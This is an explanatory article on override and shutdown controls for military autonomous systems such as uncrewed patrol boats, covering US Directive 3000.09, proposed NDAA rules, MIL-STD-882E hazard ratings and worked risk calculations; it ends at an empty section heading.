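# Override and Shutdown Controls in Military Autonomous Systems, and Who Can Overrule the Engineers

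## What override and shutdown controls are, and who decides on them

Override and shutdown controls, or *stop controls*, are the means by which a person, a separate device or a military autonomous system itself ends, blocks or reverses the system's action. They include abort commands, deactivation procedures, engine cutoffs, the behavior that engineers program into a drone for when its radio link fails, and the separate devices that destroy a missile when it strays toward people.

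Engineers build and test stop controls, but in most armed forces someone else decides whether a system whose stop control sometimes fails is good enough to buy and deploy. The United States has published more than other countries about both the engineering and these decisions, so most of the examples here are American.

### Where an operator can stop a patrol boat

The US Navy operates the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot uncrewed speedboat built by the Maryland company BlackSea Technologies. In March 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that GARCs had logged more than 450 hours on patrol in the campaign against Iran. Military Times' *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (2026) found no indication at that point that American forces had used uncrewed vessels for strikes. On July 17 the Navy took the GARC through its first live-fire exercise, against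 the hulk of an old assault ship off Hawaii. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) quotes the division's commanding officer as saying that the boat's designers had originally meant it for a limited set of tasks. A rival boat, Saronic's Corsair, also moved into an armed role within weeks. One helped recover two service members from a downed helicopter in June, and three struck an Iranian naval base in July, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026).

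A simplified example is a boat of this kind that begins as an unarmed scout and later carries a weapon. Someone or something can stop it at five points.

Before launch, a commander can decline to send the system. This is the most dependable of the five stops because it needs no radio link or working onboard software. But a boat that hasn't been launched can still do harm if its engine starts. On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a California harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

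Before the weapon is armed, it is aboard but cannot fire. An *interlock*, a device that blocks an action until a condition is met, might keep it disarmed until the boat has cleared the harbor and an operator has sent an arming command. The operator can withhold that command, or reverse it on the way home.

Before the boat fires, the operator can refuse a target or call off an attack the software has prepared. The time available to do this depends on the design, and in some designs the boat fires without waiting for the operator's response.

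Once the missile is in flight, the stop command has to reach it rather than the boat. Some missiles accept an abort command. Some vehicles carry a *flight termination system*, a separate device that cuts thrust or destroys the vehicle when it endangers people. A munition with neither cannot be recalled, so the last real chance to stop it is before it is fired. If the boat itself is the explosive, the equivalent stage is its final run, when a stop command disarms it or cuts its engine.

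Once contact is lost, no human command can reach the boat, and it follows its programming. Engineers call this *lost-link behavior*. The boat may halt, circle, return to a set point or carry on, which can mean attacking. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles before diving on its target), could pursue a target the operator had already selected after the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Losing the link therefore stops only some weapons.

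All five stops are supposed to leave the boat in a *safe state*, the condition its designers want it to enter when someone stops it or it develops a fault. For an armed boat, the safety of the obvious choice, weapon disarmed and engine off, depends on what else is moving nearby, because a stopped boat is an obstacle. The Japan Times (2025) reported that during a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials worked on a software glitch, a second hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Nobody had ordered the stall, but a deliberate shutdown would have created the same obstacle. A stop command for one boat in a group may therefore have to reach the others as well.

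### Two things called an override

An *override* is a human command that replaces the system's own decision. It can either stop the system or disable a control that would have stopped it. An operator who sees the patrol boat closing on a fishing vessel and orders it to halt is using the first kind. An operator under fire who switches off the engine's overheating cutoff to keep the boat running is using the second, as is one who disables a geofence (a software boundary that the boat may not cross) or an interlock on the weapon.

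Both kinds of override can be sensible. Overriding a cutoff, for example, may make sense if the cutoff would protect a bearing but lose the whole boat. The phrase "the operator can override the system" is a problem in a specification that doesn't name the kind of override, because a reader will probably find it reassuring. The kind of override is always stated below.

### Three classes of weapon autonomy

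How much an override can achieve depends on which decisions the machine makes alone. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons into classes on this basis. (The Trump administration has since renamed the department the Department of War.) There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so public debate relies heavily on the American terms.

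A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Our boat is semi-autonomous if the operator selects one hostile vessel on a screen and the boat's missile homes in on it. A "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla, but not every vessel of a certain model.

An *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once it is activated. The boat is one if someone switches it on, assigns it a stretch of water and leaves the choice of targets to its software. Another is the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s. It can loiter for up to nine hours, wait for emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and dive on the source.

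An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon that, by definition, operators can stop. It selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. An example is a boat that fires on incoming attack craft while a sailor watches, ready to stop the firing.

The three classes differ mainly in who selects the target, so control does not always fall as autonomy rises. Only the operator-supervised class is defined by a chance to intervene after the target is selected. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if no one can call it back. An operator-supervised gun that chooses its own targets may be easier to stop.

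The phrases *human in the loop* and *human on the loop* come from outside the directive. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless the person intervenes. Just Security matches the first roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. The difference matters for the patrol boat when the sailor is distracted or the link drops, because an in-the-loop boat then holds fire while an on-the-loop boat shoots.

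Some senior officers have wrongly believed that Pentagon policy requires a human in the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who thought so. Allen replied that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement, and the 2023 directive did not add one. It calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard. The phrase "human in the loop" has since appeared in military doctrine. Revised targeting principles, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, describe it as current practice and anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Asked about the change, an official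 told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", though how much that reassures depends on which decisions count as critical.

One machine can also move between classes without any change to its hardware. Anduril, an American defense company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator *on* the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the drones, as used, in the semi-autonomous class. If only a rule or a software setting makes the weapon wait for an operator's approval, whoever can change it can remove that stop control.

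The patrol boat is initially outside all three classes because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. General military safety standards cover it, but the special rules on autonomy in weapons apply only once it carries a weapon. By then the boat already has its engine controls, radio link and lost-link behavior, which may have been designed only for scouting. These boundaries may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system. If that software runs ashore, a cutoff switch on the boat controls only the last step of an attack.

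### Who controls what

Eight kinds of people have a hand in the boat's stop controls.

- The design engineer controls how a stop works: which signal cuts the engine, and what the boat does when no signal comes.
- The safety engineer controls the analysis of what could go wrong and how much risk remains after the fixes.
- The tester controls the trials and the record of what happened in them.
- The program manager controls the schedule and the program's money, and so which faults the team repairs first.
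- The acquisition executive, a senior official above the program manager, controls whether the purchase goes ahead.
- The commander controls use: where the boat goes, when its crew ashore arms it, and how much it may do alone.
- The legislator controls funding and the law, and can demand explanations in public.
- The supplier controls the product's inner workings, often including the source code and the updates.

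The lines between them are less clear in practice. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 holds developers accountable for code that AI tools write for them and requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The routine that cuts the boat's engine would presumably count as such a function, but it may belong to more than one company. According to a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global, a person with direct knowledge of the two California accidents said both involved human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

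The senior posts are changing too. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for working out its details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Navy plans "Delegated Autonomy Levels" that define what a unit, crewed or not, may do without waiting for headquarters. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon after the June memorandum, and his office published his warning against any revision that shortens testing or limits operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

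### Knowledge and authority

The main difficulty is that the people who best know how a stop control can fail seldom decide whether the armed forces buy or use the system. To take two invented but typical examples, a design engineer might know that the cutoff signal shares an antenna with the video feed, and a tester might have seen a boat ignore a halt command twice in forty runs. The acquisition executive receives a summary, along with a budget and a date. Engineers can object, and in some cases their signature is required, but someone else normally decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

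For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and identifying risks is part of a team's job. The survey does not show that anyone overruled these officials. The uncertainty about monitoring is the greater concern for stop controls, because faults that appear only in service will go unrecorded if nobody is watching for them.

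Officials carry responsibilities that engineers do not, so it doesn't follow that the engineers should simply decide. The heaviest is responsibility for the harm that can result from leaving troops without a capability. If an autonomous boat is kept in harbor because it might fail, a crewed vessel has to do the patrol or nobody does. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and does not mean "never engaging targets". Hegseth applied the same reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo of September 28, 2026, which tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

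A safety engineer can estimate how often the patrol boat will ignore a halt command, but she has no special knowledge of how many sailors might die on the crewed patrols the boat would replace. The commander has a view on that risk but probably cannot judge her estimate.

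## What laws and policies require of override controls

The main American rules on stopping an armed boat are in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has so far concentrated on making the Pentagon report what it does. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace a series of these reporting requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. The requirements don't specify how a weapon must stop. Under them, the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify the committees when it waives the directive's review process.

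### What the directive covers

The directive covers most kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance by wire.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the patrol boat while the boat only scouts. This exclusion probably extends to many *weapons-adjacent platforms*, which are unarmed vehicles or software systems that can carry, cue or support weapons. Suppose the patrol boat finds a vessel and passes the vessel's position to an armed boat, which attacks. The directive covers the armed boat but arguably not the patrol boat's stop controls, even if the patrol boat's faulty report led to the attack.

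### The clauses on stopping

The most concrete requirement is that testing, training and doctrine together provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

Suppose a commander gives the armed boat ten miles of coastal water and four hours to attack a particular flotilla. One of the hostile vessels flees toward the edge of the area and the boat pursues it. At the boundary, the boat's software must break off the chase or ask the supervising sailor for permission to continue. If the radio link is down, the boat cannot ask and must break off.

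This stop doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, which makes it valuable when contact fails. But it protects only against attacks in the wrong place or at the wrong time. It would not stop a boat that mistook a fishing vessel for part of the flotilla while inside its permitted area and four-hour window. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a commander could let the boat operate across a whole sea for a month. The area limit also depends on the boat knowing where it is. An enemy who feeds it false navigation signals, a technique called *spoofing*, might draw it over the boundary without triggering the stop.

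A separate clause requires that the controls be readily understandable to a trained operator, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. On the patrol boat, the sailor should be able to tell from the screen whether the weapon is armed, and should know which steps disarm it. The clause applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The requirement is still fairly modest, because a clear procedure for switching off the boat's target search would seem to satisfy it even if nothing could recall a missile already in flight. The clause also doesn't specify how quickly deactivation must take effect or how often it must succeed.

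Designers must also include safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures appropriate to the harm that could follow from an unintended engagement or from interference by outsiders. For safety, the directive refers them to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for analyzing hazards. Guarding against outsiders complicates the design of any remote stop, because an enemy who can imitate the operator could send the abort command and switch off a boat during a fight. Engineers therefore have to protect the abort channel, but the protection (encryption, for example) can itself fail when the operator needs the channel.

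The broadest language on stopping comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020 and the directive repeats. One of the five principles requires AI capabilities to be *governable*, meaning that they can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people or systems can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle covers only AI capabilities, so it might not apply to an older weapon that follows fixed rules. It also doesn't specify who deactivates a system, or when. Program managers could read it as requiring a stop command that reaches a boat in the middle of an attack, or as requiring the ability to withdraw the whole fleet from service the next morning.

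### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not require a human in the loop for every engagement. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, interprets "appropriate levels of human judgment" as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not manual control of the weapon. In her example, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Under this interpretation, the directive allows a weapon to operate without any human decisions after launch.

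The directive includes the power to intervene during an engagement only in its definition of operator-supervised weapons. A program that builds an autonomous boat nobody can call off once it has begun an attack breaks no general design rule, but it cannot call the boat operator-supervised. In certain defensive uses, operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review, the approval by top Pentagon officials. This exemption gives programs a reason to fit an override that can stop the weapon mid-engagement, but the directive does not require all programs to do so.

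Even for operator-supervised weapons, the directive does not quantify the "unacceptable levels of damage" that operators must be able to prevent. It leaves numbers to officials, and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The under secretary also oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and works with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on testable requirements for the ethical principles. Any limit on how often a halt command may fail would therefore be set in those requirements or by the individual program.

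The Department of Defense's definition of failure gives some support to an engineer who wants better controls. It covers any loss of intended function, whatever the cause, and lists causes including jamming, spoofing, coding errors, human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". If a sailor presses the wrong key because the screen is confusing, the department counts that as a failure that designers should have made less likely, so a program manager cannot easily dismiss it as the sailor's mistake.

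But under the same definition, a system can't minimize failure by never engaging, which works against the most cautious stop controls. A boat that disarmed itself whenever its software calculated even a slight chance that a target was wrong would hit very few fishing vessels. It would also lose the function its buyers wanted, which is itself a failure under the definition. An engineer who proposes an automatic cutoff has to show both how many wrong attacks it would prevent and how many missions it would spoil.

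### The June memorandum and the April doctrine

President Trump's June memorandum, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive to reflect AI's changing capabilities. According to AP, it also instructs the department to be deliberate in adopting AI and to ensure that the systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase concerns who may give orders to a machine, so a weapon that nobody can recall could satisfy it if it was launched by an officer with the authority to do so.

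The 90 days ended on September 3. In July the revision was still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one since. The Pentagon seems to favor speed. In a strategy memo of January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. A faster process leaves less time to find out whether stop controls work, though it need not make them weaker.

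A revision could close one gap by specifying when an operator's choice of target expires. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The attack began as semi-autonomous because the operator chose the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now pursue the tanks one by one or must stop and request approval. If the swarm is still within its permitted area and time, the clause on limits would not halt it. If a rule ended the selection when the formation broke up, engineers could build a check for whether the formation still exists and a safe state for the swarm to enter if it does not.

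The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 sets out how American forces decide what to attack, and it guides commanders and their staffs more than designers. The Pentagon has not published it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

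Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. This is easy to apply when a person starts each attack. If software starts the attack and a person monitors it, the commander is responsible for timing that the software controls, and the override becomes the main way to exercise that responsibility. The Pentagon says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, so for now the doctrine describes a possible future use of such software. But it indicates what kind of system planners expect to use, and stop controls for such systems would have to work within the time the software takes to act.

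### What the Senate committee wants to add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, which it finished on June 10, 2026, would write the directive's review process into law and add a list of design requirements. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

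| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | No general requirement | Systems must allow it |
| Stopping an attack under way | Required by definition in operator-supervised weapons only | Systems must include means to intervene or terminate |
| Manual control | No general requirement | Fail-safe mechanisms must enable it |
| Information for the operator | Transparent feedback on system status | Adequate monitoring data |
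| Records of targeting | Technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit | Records of target-selection data and logic |
| Failures in service | Monitoring of changes that could cause failures | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |

Of these additions, the means to intervene or terminate would change the most for designers, since it would extend a feature of one class of weapon to the rest, though how far depends on qualifying words. The committee took substantial portions of its text from U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). That bill requires mechanisms to intervene in or terminate the use of force only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A supplier whose missile has no receiver for an abort command could argue that intervention is not appropriate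 to that design, in which case the people who chose the design would have decided whether the requirement applied. If the final act contains the same qualifiers, it may not be enough for engineers to win an argument for adding an abort.

Kelly's version calls for manual control when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed, which is difficult in practice for uncrewed boats. A sailor aboard a crewed ship can take the controls, but an operator ashore who tries to take over a jammed patrol boat may find that the jamming has also blocked the control signal. The requirement could mean a second link that is harder to jam, or a safe state in which the boat waits until someone reaches it, although waiting is hardly manual control. Lawmakers would be leaving this large design decision to the program.

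The incident repository would provide a shared record of near misses, which a safety engineer could use to show that a fault has occurred elsewhere. Without one, if a boat ignores a halt command during an exercise and hits nothing, the crew may mention it to the supplier, who may or may not fix it. Engineers on other programs that use the same software may never hear about it. The repository's value would depend on whether units report such events and who may read the reports.

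The text's one flat prohibition would bar anyone from using these technologies for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, it gave the Pentagon's operational test office the task of ensuring that systems work as expected against realistic opposition. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

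In early December 2026, none of this was law. The House passed its version of the act on July 22, 216 to 212. The Senate committee had approved its own bill 18 to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the floor failed on July 14, and the full Senate has not taken it up since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff began merging the two bills in September. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight judged enactment still likely, though not before December, and said the overall level of defense spending would probably be the hardest issue. Huber (2026) noted in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating the final version in late November. Days later, lawmakers had not yet agreed on the year's spending totals, according to Defense Daily's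 *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

Neither law firm lists the design rules for autonomous weapons among the main disputes. That could mean the negotiators accept them, or only that money and the war with Iran matter more. If Congress passes no act before January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress starts again. The rules might then return in much the same form, because they largely follow a bill that Senator Jack Reed wrote with Senator Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee after the Democratic victory in November.

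### British and international wording

Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and which is not legally binding. Its passage on stopping a system resembles the American "governable" principle, but it gives disengaging or deactivating the system as one example of how to respond to unintended behavior. A state could also follow the declaration by responding with limits on where the system may go.

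Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It implements the ministry's 2022 ethical principles and its policy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". That standard is about as flexible as the Pentagon's, but the British principles are firmer in calling for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. A British program can still choose a low level of control, but it should be able to identify the means it uses.

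States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They agreed on the first mandate for the subject in 2013, and an expert group was still discussing draft text in 2025. The draft included "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. The limits on duration and area resemble those in Directive 3000.09, but the directive bases them on the commander's intentions, while the UN draft ties human control to compliance with the law of war. The convention's members were due to take up the group's work at a review conference in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a rule stricter than its own policy.

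UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further and ban lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "morally repugnant". States that joined a ban would no longer need to design stop controls for these weapons, but the design of controls for semi-autonomous weapons would matter as much as before.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Critics, including the Arms Control Association, say that the central American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's list is partly an attempt to supply one. An engineer can test whether a halt command reaches a boat within two seconds, but the directive gives no basis for judging whether two seconds is fast enough.

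The US government has defended its loose standard for human judgment as deliberate. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, the US mission argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. When a ship's gun fires on incoming missiles, the crew may have only seconds, and requiring a sailor to approve each shot could lose the ship. A patrol boat in a crowded strait may have several minutes to examine a suspicious vessel, with fishing boats all around it, so allowing its weapons to operate with as little human control as the ship's gun would be reckless. "Meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, is no less ambiguous, according to Just Security.

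This is a good argument against one fixed level for all weapons, but it does not explain why a particular weapon should go into service without a stated level. Once program staff know what their boat is for, where it will operate and how fast its targets move, they can specify how quickly the operator must be able to stop it and how often the command may fail. The directive's provisions for testable requirements support this. The senior review is where senior officials check that a given design allows appropriate human judgment, but many weapons never go through it. For those weapons, the meaning of "appropriate" is settled in the ordinary purchasing process, and a safety engineer who thinks the override is too slow has to argue from her own analysis because the directive gives no figure to cite.

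## How engineers turn a hazard into a stop requirement

A safety engineer who thinks an override is too slow makes her case with Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard gives every program a common way to describe hazards, rate and reduce their risk, and keep a record. Engineers derive the stop controls a boat must have themselves, because the standard does not list them. They show that a hazard is too dangerous without a stop control, then work out how well the control has to perform.

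The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) presented the amendment alongside the department's plan for reducing harm to civilians. AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, lists autonomy, AI and autonomous weapons among the sources of hazard that programs must assess. The standard's risk levels are still in use. In May, the Department of the Air Force (2026) referred to them in its safety rules for a test complex.

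A supplier must follow the standard only if its contract requires it. Even then, only the definitions and general method are compulsory unless the contract names further tasks. One optional task is a functional hazard analysis, which identifies the possible effects of a failure in each of the boat's functions. The officials who write the contract therefore partly decide how closely anyone studies the boat's stop controls.

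### From hazard to risk level

The program manager and the supplier first write down how they will manage hazards, including who will accept the remaining risks. Then they look for the hazards. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an accident, which the standard calls a *mishap*. On the patrol boat, one hazard is that the engine can produce thrust nobody has commanded. A stray radio message, a software fault or a stuck relay could cause this, and the mishap could be a capsized support boat, as in the California harbor in June 2025.

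Distinguishing the cause, the hazard and the mishap helps because they call for different fixes. A stricter check on incoming messages deals with one cause, while an engine cutoff can work whatever the cause. Engineers enter each hazard in a *hazard tracking system*, a log that both the supplier and the government can read.

Next, engineers rate severity. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in the hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser injuries and losses. A runaway patrol boat is Catastrophic because it could kill someone. One possible death is enough for the top category, so the scale does not distinguish a boat that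 could kill one swimmer from a missile that could kill hundreds.

Engineers then rate how likely the mishap is, on a scale from A (Frequent) to F (Eliminated). The standard's mandatory text defines these levels in words. "Remote", for example, means unlikely but possible in the life of an item. Under the standard, numbers are preferable where good data exist, and an appendix gives the bands below as guidance. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

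| Probability | Suggested band | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 0.000001 to just under 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
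| Improbable (E) | Under 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The risk level determines how senior an official must sign for the risk, so a program has a practical interest in which cell of the risk matrix a hazard falls in. A hazard that can kill is rated at least Medium unless it is removed.

A program can use different definitions or a different matrix if its service formally approves them. The Air Force (2014) has restricted how its program offices may adjust the probability levels. Without such a limit, a program could lower a hazard's rating by changing the boundary between levels instead of making the boat safer.

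### Choosing a measure

Once they have a risk level, engineers look for ways to lower it. The standard lists five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness, and engineers are supposed to move down the list only when the better measures are not feasible or not enough. For a boat whose engine might start under tow, the list could look like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard. The towline attaches only when the engine's power supply is disconnected, so the engine cannot start.
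2. Alter the design to make the mishap rarer or milder. The engine cannot exceed walking pace in harbor.
3. Add an engineered feature or device. A separate cutoff stops the engine if the boat accelerates without a valid command.
4. Add a warning device. A siren sounds before the engine starts.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The towing crew keeps its distance and practices sending the halt command.

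An operator's override draws on the last three. The circuit that cuts the engine is an engineered device, the alarm on the sailor's screen is a warning, and pressing the right key in time depends on training. The override fails if any of these fails. By contrast, a disconnected engine stays off whether or not anyone is watching and however experienced the crew is. An override that depends on a trained person therefore ranks below a design change, even when its electronics are excellent.

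Two rules in the standard reinforce the ranking. Training, doctrine and warnings cannot move a hazard to Eliminated, and programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for hazards in the top two severity categories. The second rule is advice, and the standard calls for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A program manager can therefore reply that the disconnecting towline would delay delivery by a year and that the crew will train with the halt command instead.

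The standard also gives engineers little help in deciding how much protection is enough. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on applying a car-industry safety standard to military systems, points out that 882E barely defines which measures suit which level of risk. An engineer can show that a hazard is High and still find no rule that it needs, for example, two independent cutoffs.

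After choosing a measure, engineers use analysis, inspection, demonstration or testing to verify that it is present and works, and they record the results in the log. An official must then accept the remaining risk before the program exposes anyone to it. If the risk proves higher in service than the engineers thought, an official must accept it again. The standard defines *acceptable risk* as whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further measures, so the method itself sets no upper limit on risk.

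### The patrol boat in numbers

Suppose each patrol boat has a 0.02 probability of running away at some point in its life, and assume for simplicity that every runaway nobody stops leads to a mishap that could kill someone. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. With a stop control, the probability of a mishap is the probability of a runaway multiplied by the probability that the control fails to stop the boat.

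| Case | Stop fails | Probability of mishap | Cell in the matrix | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop control | Always | 0.02 | 1B | High |
| Stop control, clear radio link | 3% of the time | 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 | 1D | Serious |
| Same control under jamming | 40% of the time | 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 | 1C | High |

The stop control lowers the boat's risk class only if it fails less than 5% of the time, because the boundary between Occasional and Remote is 0.001 (0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 5%). A claimed failure rate of 3% puts the boat in Serious, while 6% leaves it in High. This failure rate is therefore one of the most consequential numbers in the safety file, and a supplier or program manager has a reason to prefer an optimistic estimate.

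The 3% figure also has to include the sailor's failures. If the electronics work 97% of the time but she notices the runaway and reacts soon enough only 90% of the time, the stop succeeds in 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%, of cases. It fails in about 13%, which raises the probability of a mishap to about 0.0025 and returns the boat's risk to High.

Real boats will meet both clear and jammed conditions, so an engineer would want to average the two results. The overall result would be High if more than about 5.4% of runaways happened under jamming. The average can still mislead if jamming makes runaways more likely, for instance by confusing the boat's navigation. The multiplication also assumes that the stop fails independently of whatever caused the runaway. If one runaway in twenty came from a fault that also disabled the stop, the probability of a mishap on a clear link would rise from 0.0006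 to about 0.0016, which is High.

Other assumptions can lower the risk level instead. If only one unstopped runaway in ten would endanger anybody, the probability in the jammed case falls from 0.008 to 0.0008, which makes the risk Serious. The unit of exposure matters even more. The standard allows engineers to count mishaps per boat lifetime, per flight hour, per missile firing or per year, among other measures. A boat that makes 200 patrols in its life has a runaway probability of roughly 0.0001 per patrol, which falls in the Remote band and makes the risk Serious even with no stop control. The standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions, and a reviewer should check them before looking at the risk level.

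The probability bands are also so wide that cutting the stop's failure rate from 3% to 0.3% would prevent nine in ten of the remaining mishaps but leave the boat in the same cell of the risk matrix. To reach Medium risk, the stop would have to fail less than once in 20,000 attempts. An engineer who wants money for the tenfold improvement therefore cannot cite a lower risk class and has to argue from the lives it would save.

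### How much analysis the software needs

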